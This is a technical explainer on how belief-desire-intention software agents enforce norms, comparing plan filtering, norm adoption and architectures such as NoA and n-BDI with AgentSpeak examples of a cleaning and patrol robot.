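# Enforcing norms in BDI agents: plan filtering and norm adoption

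## BDI agents, norms, and where compliance can be enforced

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that acts on beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. The model's vocabulary comes from the philosophy of practical reasoning, and programmers have used the model since the late 1980s for software that has to keep acting while its surroundings change. These agents often share a building, a market or a disaster area with other agents and with people, and have to respect rules there. In this field, a norm is an obligation or prohibition that is addressed to an agent and in force for a limited period. An agent may receive a norm long after the programmer has finished writing the agent.

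There are two main ways to make a running BDI agent respect such a norm. Plan filtering stops the agent from using plans that would violate the norm. Norm adoption gives the agent a goal that, when achieved, fulfils the norm. Both alter the agent's ordinary decision procedure, which is simple enough to follow step by step.

### How a BDI agent decides what to do

A BDI agent normally acts on plans that a programmer has written beforehand and stored in a plan library, rather than working out a course of action from first principles. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* that automatic planning from first principles takes too much computation for many systems that must react quickly. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System established the plan-library design in 1987. In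 1996 Anand Rao reduced it to a small logical language, AgentSpeak, and Jason is a widely used platform for running programs in an extended version of that language.

The form of a plan has hardly changed since. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, find the same components from the early systems to recent ones: a trigger, a context condition and a body. A cleaning robot might have this plan in its library:

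```
+!clean(Room) : not low_battery <- !at(Room); vacuum(Room).
```

The plan means "When I acquire the goal of cleaning a room and do not believe that my battery is low, I can go to that room and then vacuum it." Everything before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign marks something new, and the exclamation mark shows that it is a goal, not a belief. The context condition is between the colon and the arrow, and the body follows the arrow. Here the body contains a subgoal, `!at(Room)`, which needs its own plan, and an action, `vacuum(Room)`, which the robot can perform directly. `Room` is capitalized because it is a variable.

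Suppose the library holds a second plan for the same goal, quieter and slower:

```
+!clean(Room) : brush_fitted <- !at(Room); sweep(Room).
```

Now a caretaker's system asks the robot to clean room 3. The agent runs through a cycle, which it repeats for as long as it is switched on:

1. It perceives, reading its sensors and its incoming messages.
2. It updates its beliefs, adding what it newly perceives and deleting what it no longer perceives. Each change becomes an event, and so does the request, as the new goal `+!clean(room3)`.
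3. It takes one event and finds the relevant plans, those whose trigger matches. Both cleaning plans match, with `Room` set to `room3`.
4. It keeps the applicable plans, those whose context condition follows from its beliefs.
5. It commits to one of them. A selection function, which the programmer supplies, makes the choice, and the chosen plan becomes an intention.
6. It picks one of its intentions and executes a step. An action goes out to the environment. A subgoal becomes a new event, and the plan that the agent chooses for it goes on top of the plan that needed it.

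The test in step 4 checks the agent's beliefs, which may not match the facts. In Vieira and colleagues' semantics, a condition such as `not low_battery` holds whenever the belief is missing, so a robot with a broken battery sensor meets the condition. If no plan is relevant or none is applicable, the basic semantics drops the event. Practical systems treat this as a plan failure, which other plans may try to repair.

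In steps 3 to 5, the agent computes R = RelPlans(*ps*, *te*), then Ap = AppPlans(*bs*, R), and passes Ap to the selection function. Here *ps* is the plan library, *te* is the trigger of the event being handled, and *bs* is the agent's beliefs. Each member of R and Ap is a pair (*p*, θ), where *p* is a plan and θ is a substitution that gives values to variables. Such a pair is called a plan instance, or a plan option in some papers. For example, "vacuum room 3" and "vacuum room 5" are two instances of the vacuuming plan.

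The agent commits to a plan before deciding how to achieve the plan's subgoals. When the robot commits to vacuuming room 3, it has not yet chosen a route, and the one it chooses may pass through a corridor that a norm forbids it to enter. Inspecting only the top-level plan would not reveal this possible violation.

### The parts of a norm

Suppose the building's manager announces that the robot must not vacuum a room while a meeting is going on there. This norm is a prohibition whose target is the action `vacuum(Room)`. Its activation condition is that a meeting begins in the room, and its expiration condition is that the meeting ends. It may also carry a sanction, a penalty for violating it, such as a day's exclusion from that floor.

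Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, write a norm as a tuple ⟨ν, Act, Exp, id⟩. The first member, ν, is an obligation or prohibition with its target and any limits on the values of the variables. Act and Exp are the activation and expiration conditions, and id is a name. Their running case is a flood. One norm forbids every agent to evacuate people into an area Y, from the moment Y becomes unsafe until it is safe again:

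⟨F evacuate(X, Y), ¬safe(Y), safe(Y), f1⟩

F stands for "forbidden". The general norm is a template. When area 2 becomes unsafe, the agent creates a specific norm about area 2 and discards it once the area is safe, while the prohibition on area 3 stays in force. The remaining variables work differently in obligations and prohibitions. The agent can fulfil an obligation to send emergency services from a nearby area by choosing one suitable area, but it breaks the prohibition if it evacuates people from any area X into area 2.

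The tuple has no component for a sanction. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, adds one by using an older scheme from Crawford and Ostrom that ends with an "or else". For example, a passenger must have a valid ticket when riding public transport, or else pay a fine. The fine is usually another norm, which someone may also disobey, and the chain of norms ends only at a punishment that somebody can impose by force. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, by Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), keeps sanctions in separate rules with their own conditions. In its example, an agent that misses its deadline is fined unless it is in an emergency.

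The target of a norm may be an action or a state of the world. Meneguzzi and colleagues use a legal case to argue that both kinds are needed. Heroin and prescribed morphine can both leave someone under the influence of an opiate, but only the heroin breaks the law, so this prohibition has to name the act. Other norms concern the result however it comes about, such as a rule that the fire exit must never be blocked. A program can find a forbidden action by searching a BDI agent's plan bodies, which list actions explicitly. A prohibition on a state requires the agent to have some knowledge of effects, because plan bodies do not list the states their actions will bring about.

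An obligation needs a deadline because without one it can never be violated. In the language of Yan and colleagues, an obligation contains a goal *g* and a deadline *d*. The agent fulfills the obligation if *g* comes true first and violates it if *d* arrives first. A robot obliged to clean the lobby, but given no deadline, could leave it dirty for a month without violating the obligation, because it could still comply later. The deadline can be a clock time or any other condition that will eventually hold, such as the arrival of the first visitor. The language also has a maintenance condition. If that condition fails, the obligation ends without a violation, as when the lobby closes for building work and nobody needs it clean.

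A prohibition differs in this respect because a single forbidden act violates it immediately. It does not need an expiration condition, but without one, the agent has no point at which to resume what it gave up.

Most of these systems leave out permission, the third category in deontic logic (the logic of duty). Meneguzzi and colleagues note that permission can be defined from obligation (an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it) and drop it for simplicity. Winikoff and colleagues exclude it because a permission does not constrain behaviour. This is reasonable for an agent that already has a library of plans, because a bare permission gives it no plan to avoid and no goal to pursue. Permissions are useful as exceptions, such as "no vacuuming during meetings, except after a spill", but a designer can often write the exception into the conditions of the prohibition.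 NoA, an earlier architecture for agents under norms, does include permissions in its language.

### Enforcement from outside and from inside

Enforcing a norm can mean making violations impossible, punishing them from outside the agent, or changing how the agent reasons. These approaches require quite different mechanisms.

Regimentation means making it impossible to violate a norm. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a system of agents as a network of possible paths, some of which regimentation closes, and notes that this reduces the agents' autonomy. The standard examples come from electronic institutions, which are software environments that set rules for agents built by different people. In AMELI, one such framework, each agent acts through a "governor", institutional software that lets only allowed actions through. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum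 compare this to computer chess, where no player can move a rook like a bishop, and observe that a regimented norm is simply a fact about the world for the agent.

Full regimentation can be clumsy. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the carrier wait while each customer opens the parcel and checks it, but this would make the service much slower. The alternative is to leave violations possible and respond to them, which requires someone to check behaviour and someone to apply the penalty. Even with a perfect referee, a chess player can make an illegal move on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent, and accept the consequence. Grossi and colleagues point out that even when punishment is certain, agents will break a norm if the benefit exceeds the penalty.

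Neither method acts directly on the agent's internal state, which an institution normally cannot access. This limits sanctions, because a fine deters only an agent whose reasoning takes fines into account. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a commuter agent with no representation of the ticket rule. It chooses the train because the train looks cheap, and unknowingly rides without a ticket.

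Plan filtering and norm adoption are forms of enforcement inside the agent. The terminology is not settled. Yan and colleagues also use "regimentation" for cases where an agent filters out its own forbidden actions or suppresses its own plans, and the word fits to the extent that the agent cannot use a plan it has removed. However, a governor stops a forbidden action whatever the agent believes, whereas an internal filter works on the agent's own plans and beliefs, and only after norm acceptance, the agent's decision to let a norm it has perceived affect its behaviour. For example, the filter will not keep the robot quiet if the robot does not know that a meeting has started.

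### Where a norm can enter the cycle

A norm can act on the cycle at the goals, at the plan library, or at the choice among applicable plans.

One way to enforce a norm through an agent's goals is to add an event. If the robot accepts an obligation to clean the lobby before eight o'clock, it can post `+!clean(lobby)` to itself, and from step 3 onward the cycle treats this goal like any other. Norm adoption means enforcing a norm in this way, by giving the agent a goal whose achievement fulfils the norm. Norms can also remove goals at this point. NBDI, one of the architectures that Yan and colleagues survey, selects only desires that comply with the norms the agent has adopted.

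The agent can respond to the meeting-room prohibition by removing the vacuuming plan from its plan library until the norm expires. In the notation above, it computes the relevant plans from *ps* without that plan. The robot then sweeps room 3, but it also can't vacuum room 5, where nobody is meeting. The agent can avoid this side effect by intervening one stage later, leaving the library unchanged and deleting from Ap only the instance with `Room` set to `room3`. Both methods are forms of plan filtering, which means enforcing a norm by making plans, or plan instances, that would violate it unavailable for selection. The cruder form, which removes the whole plan, is called plan suppression.

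The norm can also influence the selection function while every instance stays in Ap. The agent may then rank a violating plan lower but still choose it if the alternatives are worse. This is one way to build a norm-aware agent, meaning one that weighs norms and the consequences of violating them when it chooses what to do. It is not filtering, because it removes no plans.

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck published an early design in 2009. According to the review *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), its interpreter scans the plan library, removes plans that violate prohibitions and generates new plans for obligations. This pairing is natural because an agent can respect a prohibition by not doing something, while most obligations require it to act, and removing plans will not make an idle robot clean a lobby. Filtering can sometimes serve an obligation too. Meneguzzi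 and colleagues mention an obligation to move to a certain location, with which an agent can comply by choosing only among movement plans that lead there, but this works only if the agent already has some reason to move.

Both methods depend on the other plans in the library. If the robot has no brush fitted when it gives up vacuuming room 3, no applicable plan remains and its own goal of cleaning the room fails. An adopted goal also fails if the library has no relevant plan for it, and the agent then violates an obligation it had accepted.

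## Plan filtering: removing plans that would break a prohibition

In *Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (2009), Meneguzzi and Luck enforce prohibitions by suppressing the plans that would break them. The agent regains those plans when the prohibition expires.

The method grew out of an attempt to make AgentSpeak agents more independent. A year earlier, *Extending agent languages for autonomy* (Meneguzzi, 2008) had outlined agents that put together new plans while running, generate their own goals and recruit other agents to help. Such agents may behave unexpectedly, so their designer needs a way to rule out unwanted behaviour. Meneguzzi proposed a "meta-level" toolkit, a set of operations that act on the agent's own plans rather than on the outside world.

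### From acceptance to expiration

A norm reaches the agent as an ordinary perception. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, the agent may ignore it or change its behaviour. If the agent accepts the norm, it checks whether the norm has already expired. If it has not, the agent adds two plans to its library, one triggered by the activation condition and one by the expiration condition. Enforcement then uses the normal BDI cycle, in which a change in belief becomes an event that triggers the matching plan.

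At the moment of acceptance, each condition either holds or does not, which gives four combinations:

| Activation condition | Expiration condition | Consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does not hold | Does not hold | It keeps all its plans and waits for activation |
| Holds | Does not hold | The prohibition applies at once, and the agent waits for expiration |
| Does not hold | Holds | The norm has expired, so nothing changes |
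| Holds | Holds | The norm has expired, so nothing changes |

When the norm already applies, the agent has to start the activation procedure itself, because an AgentSpeak plan responds to a change in beliefs and a belief the agent already holds produces no new event. A permanent prohibition is one such case, since its activation condition is true from the start and its expiration condition never becomes true. When neither condition holds, the expiration condition may become true first. The agent then has to discard the waiting activation plan. Otherwise, a later activation would suppress plans, and no expiration event would follow to restore them.

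On activation, the agent does four things:

1. It drops any current intention that would violate the prohibition.
2. It scans its plan library for plans that would violate the prohibition.
3. It suppresses those plans, so that it can no longer select them.
4. It records which plans it has suppressed.

On expiration, it consults the record and restores the plans.

The agent has to drop intentions because suppressing plans only affects later choices. An intention is a stack of plans that the agent has already chosen and partly instantiated, and it would keep running even if the agent removed the original plans from the library.

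This arrangement takes little computation because the agent searches its plan library once each time a norm is activated, rather than checking every candidate plan against every norm on every cycle. Until the norm expires, the agent selects plans exactly as before, but from a shorter list.

There is a short delay, though, before a prohibition takes effect, because the activation plan goes through the agent's cycle like any other plan. The agent must first select the event that triggers the plan and then execute its steps. Meanwhile, it may execute a forbidden step of an older intention. A programmer can prevent this by writing selection functions that put norm handling ahead of other work.

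### What AgentSpeak lacked

A plan in the original AgentSpeak language can act on the environment, change beliefs and post goals, but it cannot alter the plan library. *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)* (Meneguzzi and Luck, 2009), a companion paper on planning, notes that interpreters such as Jason generally provide this ability through internal actions. These are plan steps that run code inside the interpreter without affecting the environment.

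To process norms, an agent needs operators for adding plans, since it installs its own activation and expiration plans. It also needs operators for reading stored plans, including their steps and effects, for suppressing and restoring those plans, and for inspecting its intentions and dropping some of them.

The released implementation is, according to Meneguzzi (2009) in *Iovis*, an AgentSpeak interpreter based on Jason. A developer adds a library of Java actions to Jason and includes a file of norm-processing plans in the agent. The download contains an example agent whose plans change as a script runs. Winikoff and colleagues nevertheless class the method as unusable with an off-the-shelf BDI platform, because it depends on these extra facilities for reasoning about plans. However, most of the norm processing is ordinary AgentSpeak code, so moving it to another platform would mainly require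 supplying equivalent actions there.

Meneguzzi and Luck's implementation shows that an agent can rewrite its plan library in response to norms while it runs. They report no measurements, such as how long a scan takes in a large library, how many violations it prevents or how many goals the agent loses. Readers have to work out from the algorithm how the method handles awkward cases.

### Searching for actions and searching for states

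The agent uses two different searches, depending on whether the prohibition concerns an action or a state of the world.

When an action is forbidden, plan filtering compares it with each step in the body of every plan. A plan that contains a matching step is an offending plan.

When a state is forbidden, the agent compares it with the declared effects of each plan. AgentSpeak plans do not normally list their effects, but in their work on planning, Meneguzzi and Luck derived them from the belief changes that a programmer had written into the plan body. Their example plan for moving an object first deletes the belief that the object is in its old place, then adds the belief that it is in the new one. A program can therefore list the object's presence in the new place as an effect. If a prohibition says that nothing may be at the loading bay, this plan matches, because the new place is a variable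 and could be the loading bay.

The search for states is only as reliable as these declarations. If a programmer wrote a plan that drives a forklift to the loading bay and left the robot's sensors to report its new position, the plan body contains no belief change to find, so the filter keeps the plan and running it brings about the forbidden state. If a plan wrongly declares a forbidden effect, the agent discards a harmless plan.

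Winikoff and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by prohibiting an action that leads to the forbidden state, rather than the state itself. For example, a rule against being on a train without a ticket becomes a rule against boarding without one. They acknowledge that the two rules are not equivalent, but the substitution often works, and it lets the agent use the more reliable search.

### The robot and the classified room

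Meneguzzi and Luck illustrate suppression with a robot that may not enter a classified room. A small library for such a robot could look like this, with a label in front of each plan and `true` as a context condition that always holds:

```
p1:  +!patrol : true <- enter(lobby); enter(classified_room); enter(store).
p2:  +!patrol : true <- enter(lobby); enter(store).
p3:  +!fetch(files) : true <- enter(classified_room); pick_up(files).
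p4:  +!recharge : true <- enter(dock); plug_in.
```

Suppose the room is off limits during an audit. In the tuple notation for norms, the prohibition is:

⟨F enter(classified_room), audit_begun, audit_over, n1⟩

The robot accepts the norm the day before the audit, and installs a plan for `+audit_begun` and a plan for `+audit_over`. Apart from those two, its library changes as follows:

| Time | Plans the robot can select | Plans on the suppression record |
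|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | p1, p2, p3, p4 | none |
| During the audit | p2, p4 | p1, p3 |
| After the audit | p1, p2, p3, p4 | none |

If someone asks for a patrol during the audit, only p2 matches, so the robot patrols without entering the classified room. It does not weigh the prohibition when choosing, because p1 is no longer available. Recharging works as before.

Suppose the audit begins while the robot is in the lobby, one step into p1. The robot should stop following p1, but if it deletes the whole intention, it also loses the goal of patrolling and stops in the lobby, even though p2 would have let it finish. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, describe a Jason internal action that instead removes a single goal from an intention and makes the plan that needed it fail. The programmer can then provide a recovery plan that looks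 for another way to patrol.

If the robot is already inside the classified room when the audit begins, it can stay there without violating a prohibition on the action `enter(classified_room)`, but it immediately violates a prohibition on the state `at(classified_room)`. Removing plans cannot get the robot out, because it needs a goal of leaving and plan filtering cannot supply one.

Restoring a removed plan can change the agent's later behavior if the plan returns to a different position in the library. Meneguzzi and Luck note that Jason inserts a new plan at the beginning or the end of the library, and that their interpreter consults earlier plans first. If an agent that consults plans in this order restores p1 at the end, p2 now comes before p1, and the robot will keep making the shorter patrol after the audit is over. Marking plans as unavailable and leaving them in place avoids this problem.

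### A forbidden action inside a subgoal

The search for actions covers the steps written in a plan's own body. It does not follow the plan's subgoals, so an action can be hidden one level down. Two more plans for the robot show what happens:

```
p5:  +!deliver(Parcel, Room) : true <- pick_up(Parcel); !visit(Room); put_down(Parcel).
p6:  +!visit(Room) : true <- enter(Room).
```

When the audit begins, the robot finds no step in p5 that matches `enter(classified_room)`, so it leaves that plan available. It suppresses p6, which has a matching step because `Room` can take the value `classified_room`. When the robot is then asked to deliver a parcel to the classified room, it selects p5, picks up the parcel, posts the subgoal of visiting the room, and finds that it has no plan for that subgoal.

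The robot has not broken the norm, because any plan that would carry out the hidden action is in the same library and the scan reaches it. But the agent gets no advance warning. It commits to a delivery that it could have known was impossible, and discovers this when it is already holding the parcel. This problem follows from the algorithm, but the paper does not report it.

What happens next depends on how the programmer has prepared for failure. As Hübner and colleagues explain, Jason suspends the intention and posts an event saying that the delivery goal has failed. A plan for that event can put the parcel back. Jason does not undo any actions itself, because backtracking cannot reverse actions in the outside world. If no plan handles the event, Jason discards it along with the suspended intention. If the programmer's plan simply retries the failed goal, the robot starts each attempt with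 `pick_up(Parcel)` and keeps failing until the audit ends.

A deeper scan could follow each subgoal to the plans that might achieve it. But p5 is harmless when the parcel is for the store, and a subgoal may have both plans that comply with the prohibition and plans that break it, so the scan would need a rule for how many possible violations make a parent plan unacceptable. Suppressing p5 whenever a violation is possible would prevent the robot from making any deliveries.

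Plans added to the library after the scan are a more serious problem, because the method, as described, searches only when the prohibition becomes active. Meneguzzi and Luck's own planner is a fairly mild case, since it builds each new plan entirely out of calls to existing lower-level plans, and so a new plan contains no forbidden action directly. If the planner works from the library as it stands during the prohibition, it cannot use the suppressed plans either. A forbidden state is harder to catch, because the new plan's body consists of subgoals and has no declared effects of its own.

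Hübner and colleagues mention an extension in which an agent without a relevant plan asks other agents for one. An agent that combined this extension with plan suppression could ask how to visit the classified room and receive a copy of the plan it had suppressed. To prevent that, it would have to check every incoming plan against the prohibitions in force.

### A goal with no plans left

During the audit, p3 is unavailable and the robot has no other plan for fetching the files, so a request for them fails. This also follows from the algorithm, and in a sense it is correct, because if the files are in the classified room, the robot has no permitted way to get them.

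When a goal fails because its plans have been suppressed, the ordinary failure event does not include the reason. Hübner and colleagues describe a lack of relevant or applicable plans as the agent "not knowing how to do something". After suppression, a robot that may not fetch the files is in the same position as one that never learned to fetch them. The person who asked would probably like to hear "not until the audit is over". The robot has the information for that reply in its record of suppressed plans, but the programmer has to write a recovery plan that looks it up. The method also does not postpone the request. When p3 comes back, the robot will fetch the files only if something has preserved the goal or someone asks again.

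Suppression also prevents the agent from making exceptions. If a fire starts in the classified room during the audit, the agent can't use a plan for entering the room to put it out, however much is at stake. Winikoff and colleagues criticize the 2009 design because the agent can't decide to violate a norm intentionally. The agent can ignore the norm altogether at the beginning, but it makes that choice before it knows about the fire, and it can't make an exception once it has accepted the prohibition. For some rules, such as a ban on entering a classified room, designers want this restriction because an agent that could reason its way around the rule would be less useful to them.

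### A plan with only some offending instances

The robot uses p6 to visit every room, so suppressing the plan during the audit stops deliveries to the store and the lobby as well as to the classified room. This happens even though only one value of `Room` is forbidden.

The agent could apply a stricter test and suppress a plan only if it names the classified room. It would then suppress p1 and p3 but keep p6, which the robot could use to enter the classified room. If the agent can only suppress whole plans, a general plan is available either for every room or for none.

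In the flood example from Meneguzzi and colleagues, an emergency plan has six possible instances, three of which evacuate people to an area that has become unsafe. An agent that suppressed the whole plan would also lose the three safe evacuations, including the only instance that complies with every norm in the example.

In a 2015 paper with three co-authors, Meneguzzi and Luck described the approach of their own 2009 system as a "coarse blanket retraction" of plans. They said that its norms could refer only to very specific instances of a plan or to all its instances, and they judged this a serious obstacle to wide adoption. Their later system examines individual plan instances.

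A programmer who stays with the 2009 method can reduce the problem by writing more specific plans. With a separate visiting plan for each room, the agent would suppress only the plan for the classified room. But the programmer would lose the convenience of variables and have to guess which distinctions future norms will depend on, even though the method is meant for norms that nobody knew about when the agent was written.

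### Two prohibitions that overlap

The 2009 paper itself reports a case in which the agent can violate a prohibition. Suppose two prohibitions forbid the same plan, one from 12 to 14 and the other from 11 to 15. The plan should be unavailable from 11 until 15. But when the shorter prohibition expires at 14, the agent restores the plans it suppressed because of that prohibition, without checking whether another norm still forbids them. The agent can then select the plan between 14 and 15, while the longer prohibition is still in force.

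For the robot, this could be an audit from 11 to 15 and a confidential meeting from 12 to 14, both in the classified room. When the meeting ends, p3 returns to the plan library. If someone then asks for the files, the robot enters the room during the audit. It has accepted both norms and has correct beliefs about them, but nothing in its normal cycle will stop it, because the cycle relies on forbidden plans being absent from the library.

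The exact order of events depends on how an implementation suppresses plans. If the agent deletes plans and keeps a separate record for each norm, it will not find p3 when it scans at 12, so it will correctly not restore p3 at 14. But if the prohibitions run from 11 to 14 and from 12 to 15, this agent fails too. It deletes p3 at 11, finds nothing to record at 12, and restores p3 at 14, an hour before the later prohibition ends.

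One repair is for the agent to keep a list of the norms that forbid each suppressed plan. It adds a norm to the list when the norm is activated, removes it when the norm expires, and restores the plan only when the list is empty. The scan must include plans that are already suppressed, so that the second norm to forbid p3 is added to p3's list. Another repair is to check each plan against all the prohibitions still in force before restoring it, which takes more searching but needs no list. Neither repair changes how the agent chooses among the remaining plans.

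## Norm adoption: turning an obligation into a goal

Norm adoption gives an idle robot the goal it needs when it is obliged to have the lobby clean by eight o'clock. But people use "adoption" for several different changes in an agent, some of which can happen without the others.

### Four steps from hearing of a norm to holding it

Suppose the robot receives the lobby rule as a message. It could stop after any of these steps:

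| Step | What the agent gains | An agent that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A belief that the norm exists and applies to it | Knows the rule and gives it no weight |
| Acceptance | A decision to let the norm affect its behaviour | Is ready to comply, but has nothing to do yet |
| Goal formation | The goal of having the lobby clean | Cleans as long as its reason for accepting the norm lasts |
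| Internalisation | A motive to comply that needs no sanction or reward | Cleans whether or not anyone checks |

Recognizing a norm takes more work when nobody announces it. In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues distinguish explicit evidence, such as a message that states the norm, from implicit evidence, such as what most other agents do or which acts are punished. A robot that sees another robot pay a fine for a dirty lobby could infer the rule. They call recognition "objective" because the agent consults only its knowledge of the world, and a norm's inconvenience to the agent doesn't make it less likely to exist.

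Some designs produce agents that obey every norm they recognise. One is EMIL, a framework in which agents learn norms by watching each other. Anyone who can convince such an agent that a norm exists can control it, and Criado and colleagues count this automatic obedience as EMIL's main disadvantage.

An agent may accept a norm and still violate it in some cases. For example, a driver who accepts the speed limit may exceed it on the way to a hospital. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, therefore separates accepting a norm from deciding whether to comply with it once it becomes relevant.

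Internalising a norm changes the motive for following it, but may leave the behaviour the same. Someone who first wore a seat belt to avoid a fine and now feels uneasy without one has internalised the rule.

### Why an agent would accept a norm

An autonomous agent does not take on a goal merely because somebody else wants it to. It has to see some connection with what it already wants. There are several possible connections, and each breaks under different conditions:

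- **Sanction.** The agent wants to avoid the penalty. It loses this reason when it believes that nobody will check.
- **Reward or exchange.** The agent cleans in return for something, such as time at a charging point. It stops when the other side stops paying.
- **Authority.** The agent has taken on a role and accepts what the person in charge of that role demands. It would accept the opposite instruction just as readily.
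- **Shared purpose.** The agent wants visitors not to slip, and the rule helps. It needs no penalty, but it may skip the cleaning on a day when the building is closed.
- **Respect for norms as such.** The agent already has a general goal of complying with norms, so it needs no further argument for this one.

Other agents' opinions can matter too. Criado and colleagues give the example of an agent that rejects a norm because most agents in its society do not consider it important.

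Two robots may follow a rule to clean the lobby every morning for different reasons, and a designer will see no difference until the inspector is away. To predict what each robot will do then, the designer has to know why it accepted the rule. Many implementations do not represent that reason. Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 method, for example, starts with a norm that the agent has already accepted and works the same way whatever the reason.

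### Posting the goal

Meneguzzi and Luck's method handles obligations with the same activation and expiration conditions it uses for plan suppression. When an obligation becomes active, the agent posts a goal to achieve the required state or performs the required action. When the obligation expires, the agent removes the plan that posted the goal or performed the action.

Take an obligation to have the floor clean at 8:00 until Christmas. With O for "obligatory", the norm is:

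⟨O clean(floor), time(8,0), christmas, n2⟩

When the robot accepts it, it adds two plans to its library:

```
n2_start:  +time(8,0) : true <- !clean(floor).
n2_end:    +christmas : true <- .remove_plan(n2_start).
```

The last step of `n2_end` is an internal action that deletes the first plan. If the robot accepts the norm at noon on 1 December, neither condition holds and it waits. At 8:00 the next morning, its clock produces the belief `time(8,0)`, which triggers `n2_start`. This plan posts `!clean(floor)`, and the robot chooses between vacuuming and sweeping as it would for any other request. A minute later it deletes the belief about the time, so the same belief counts as new the next morning and triggers the plan again. The robot accepts the norm once and posts the goal every morning from 2 to 24 December, 23 times in all. On 25 December the plan is gone, so the robot stays in its dock.

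This is a neat use of the ordinary cycle, but the result does not quite match the norm. The robot starts cleaning at 8:00, so if the job takes twenty minutes, the floor is still dirty when it should be clean. A programmer can move the activation condition to 7:30, but only if they know how long cleaning takes. The posted goal also has no deadline. Christmas ends the whole series, but `!clean(floor)` does not specify that noon is too late. Removing `n2_start` does not affect an intention that is already running, so a robot still cleaning when Christmas began would carry on.

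Another mismatch is that posting `!clean(floor)` in AgentSpeak makes the agent look for a plan with that trigger, even if the floor is already clean. Programmers can handle this with Hübner and colleagues' programming patterns, adding a plan that finishes immediately if the agent believes the desired state holds and ending the other plans with a test of whether they have brought that state about.

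If the norm requires an action, the body of `n2_start` contains that action, such as `vacuum(floor)`, so the robot cannot choose another method. If its vacuum cleaner breaks, it cannot fulfil the obligation by sweeping, as it could if the obligation were to have the floor clean.

### NoA: obligations as the source of motivation

Meneguzzi and Luck's agent has goals of its own, and obligations add to them. Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) give norms a larger role in *NoA*, where an agent acts because it has an obligation to achieve a state or perform an action. Prohibitions restrict what it may do, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. The agent has beliefs, plans and norms. Unlike agents in BOID and N-2APL, it does not weigh obligations against a separate set of desires. This suits the business transactions on which Kollingbaum and Norman tested the architecture, where an agent's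 job is largely to carry out its contracts.

NoA agents use ready-made plans, as other BDI agents do. But according to Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, each plan also declares the state that executing it will bring about. When an obligation requires a state, the agent looks for a plan with that state among its effects. Imagine that the cleaning robot has a plan for preparing the lobby for a reception, which mops the floor and then sets out chairs. An AgentSpeak robot with the goal `!clean(lobby)` would overlook this plan, because its trigger is a different goal. A NoA robot could find it through its declared effects, but the plan would also set out chairs, which the obligation didn't require. When an obligation names an action, the agent can't fulfil it without a plan for exactly that action.

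Obligations motivate a NoA agent to act but do not force it to obey. The agent labels options that would violate another norm instead of filtering them out, and then decides whether to follow or violate its norms.

Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate the architecture with a research facility that signs a contract to analyse a company's data. The contract obliges the facility to deliver results and forbids it to disclose the data. To meet this obligation, the facility's agent looks for a computing service, and each available service comes with another contract. A free service obliges its users to publish their data, and a commercial one obliges them to pay a fee that exceeds the facility's budget. The agent therefore cannot pursue its original obligation without taking on a new one, and either choice would break its agreement with the company. It can ask the company for a larger budget or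 for permission to disclose the data. If a programmer had written the obligation into the agent as a plain goal, the agent would have no record of whose norm it was or whom to ask.

An agent with no motives except norms also needs some basis for accepting its first contract. In their work on norm adoption, Kollingbaum and Norman treat consistency with the norms an agent already holds as critical. This test can rule out a contract, but it gives the agent no reason to sign one. Someone else, such as the company that deploys the agent, has to provide that reason. That is acceptable for a purchasing agent acting for its owner, but it means NoA's account of motivation begins after the agent has taken on its role.

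### n-BDI: norms and desires with degrees

Criado and colleagues' n-BDI architecture keeps the agent's desires and lets norms influence them. Every belief, desire and intention has a degree between 0 and 1, so an agent can believe something with partial certainty. For example, (B *p*, 0.7) means that the agent believes *p* with certainty 0.7, and (D *p*, 0.7) means that it desires *p* to degree 0.7.

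The agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate compartments called contexts, each with its own logic. Bridge rules connect the contexts by taking premises from one or more of them and adding a conclusion to another. Norms have their own contexts. In the original design, a recognition context derived norms from what the agent perceived, and a normative context turned them into new beliefs and desires. Criado and colleagues replaced these with an acquisition context for all norms in force and a compliance context for those the current situation has activated.

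The fire-rescue example from Criado and colleagues shows how the numbers move through the system. A norm obliges a fireman to abandon a rescue that becomes too risky:

⟨O, abort(R), fireman, risky(R), fireExtinguished(R), −, −⟩

The O marks an obligation, and `abort(R)` is the action it requires. The next three places hold the role the norm addresses, the activation condition and the expiration condition. The last two places are for a sanction and a reward, and this norm has neither.

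Three experts tell the fireman how important the norm is, with ratings of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The acquisition context combines these into a degree of 0.64 for the norm, somewhat above the plain average of 0.58. The fireman believes to degree 0.5 that the building is risky, and is certain of being a fireman. The activated norm then receives a degree of 0.32, which fits a simple product:

degree of the activated norm = degree of the norm × degree of belief in its activation condition = 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32

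So the norm is half active, which the 2009 method cannot express. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent would have to decide whether the building was risky, and then either post the goal of leaving or do nothing.

The compliance rules next update the fireman's desires, which help determine its intentions. The fireman believes it has a 0.5 chance of surviving if it aborts and a 0.25 chance of saving another victim if it continues. It desires both outcomes to degree 1. If it multiplied each desire by its chance of success, aborting would score 0.5 and continuing 0.25, so it would have reason to leave even though the norm threatens no punishment. If a victim were close by and the chance of success were 0.8, the same calculation would favour continuing.

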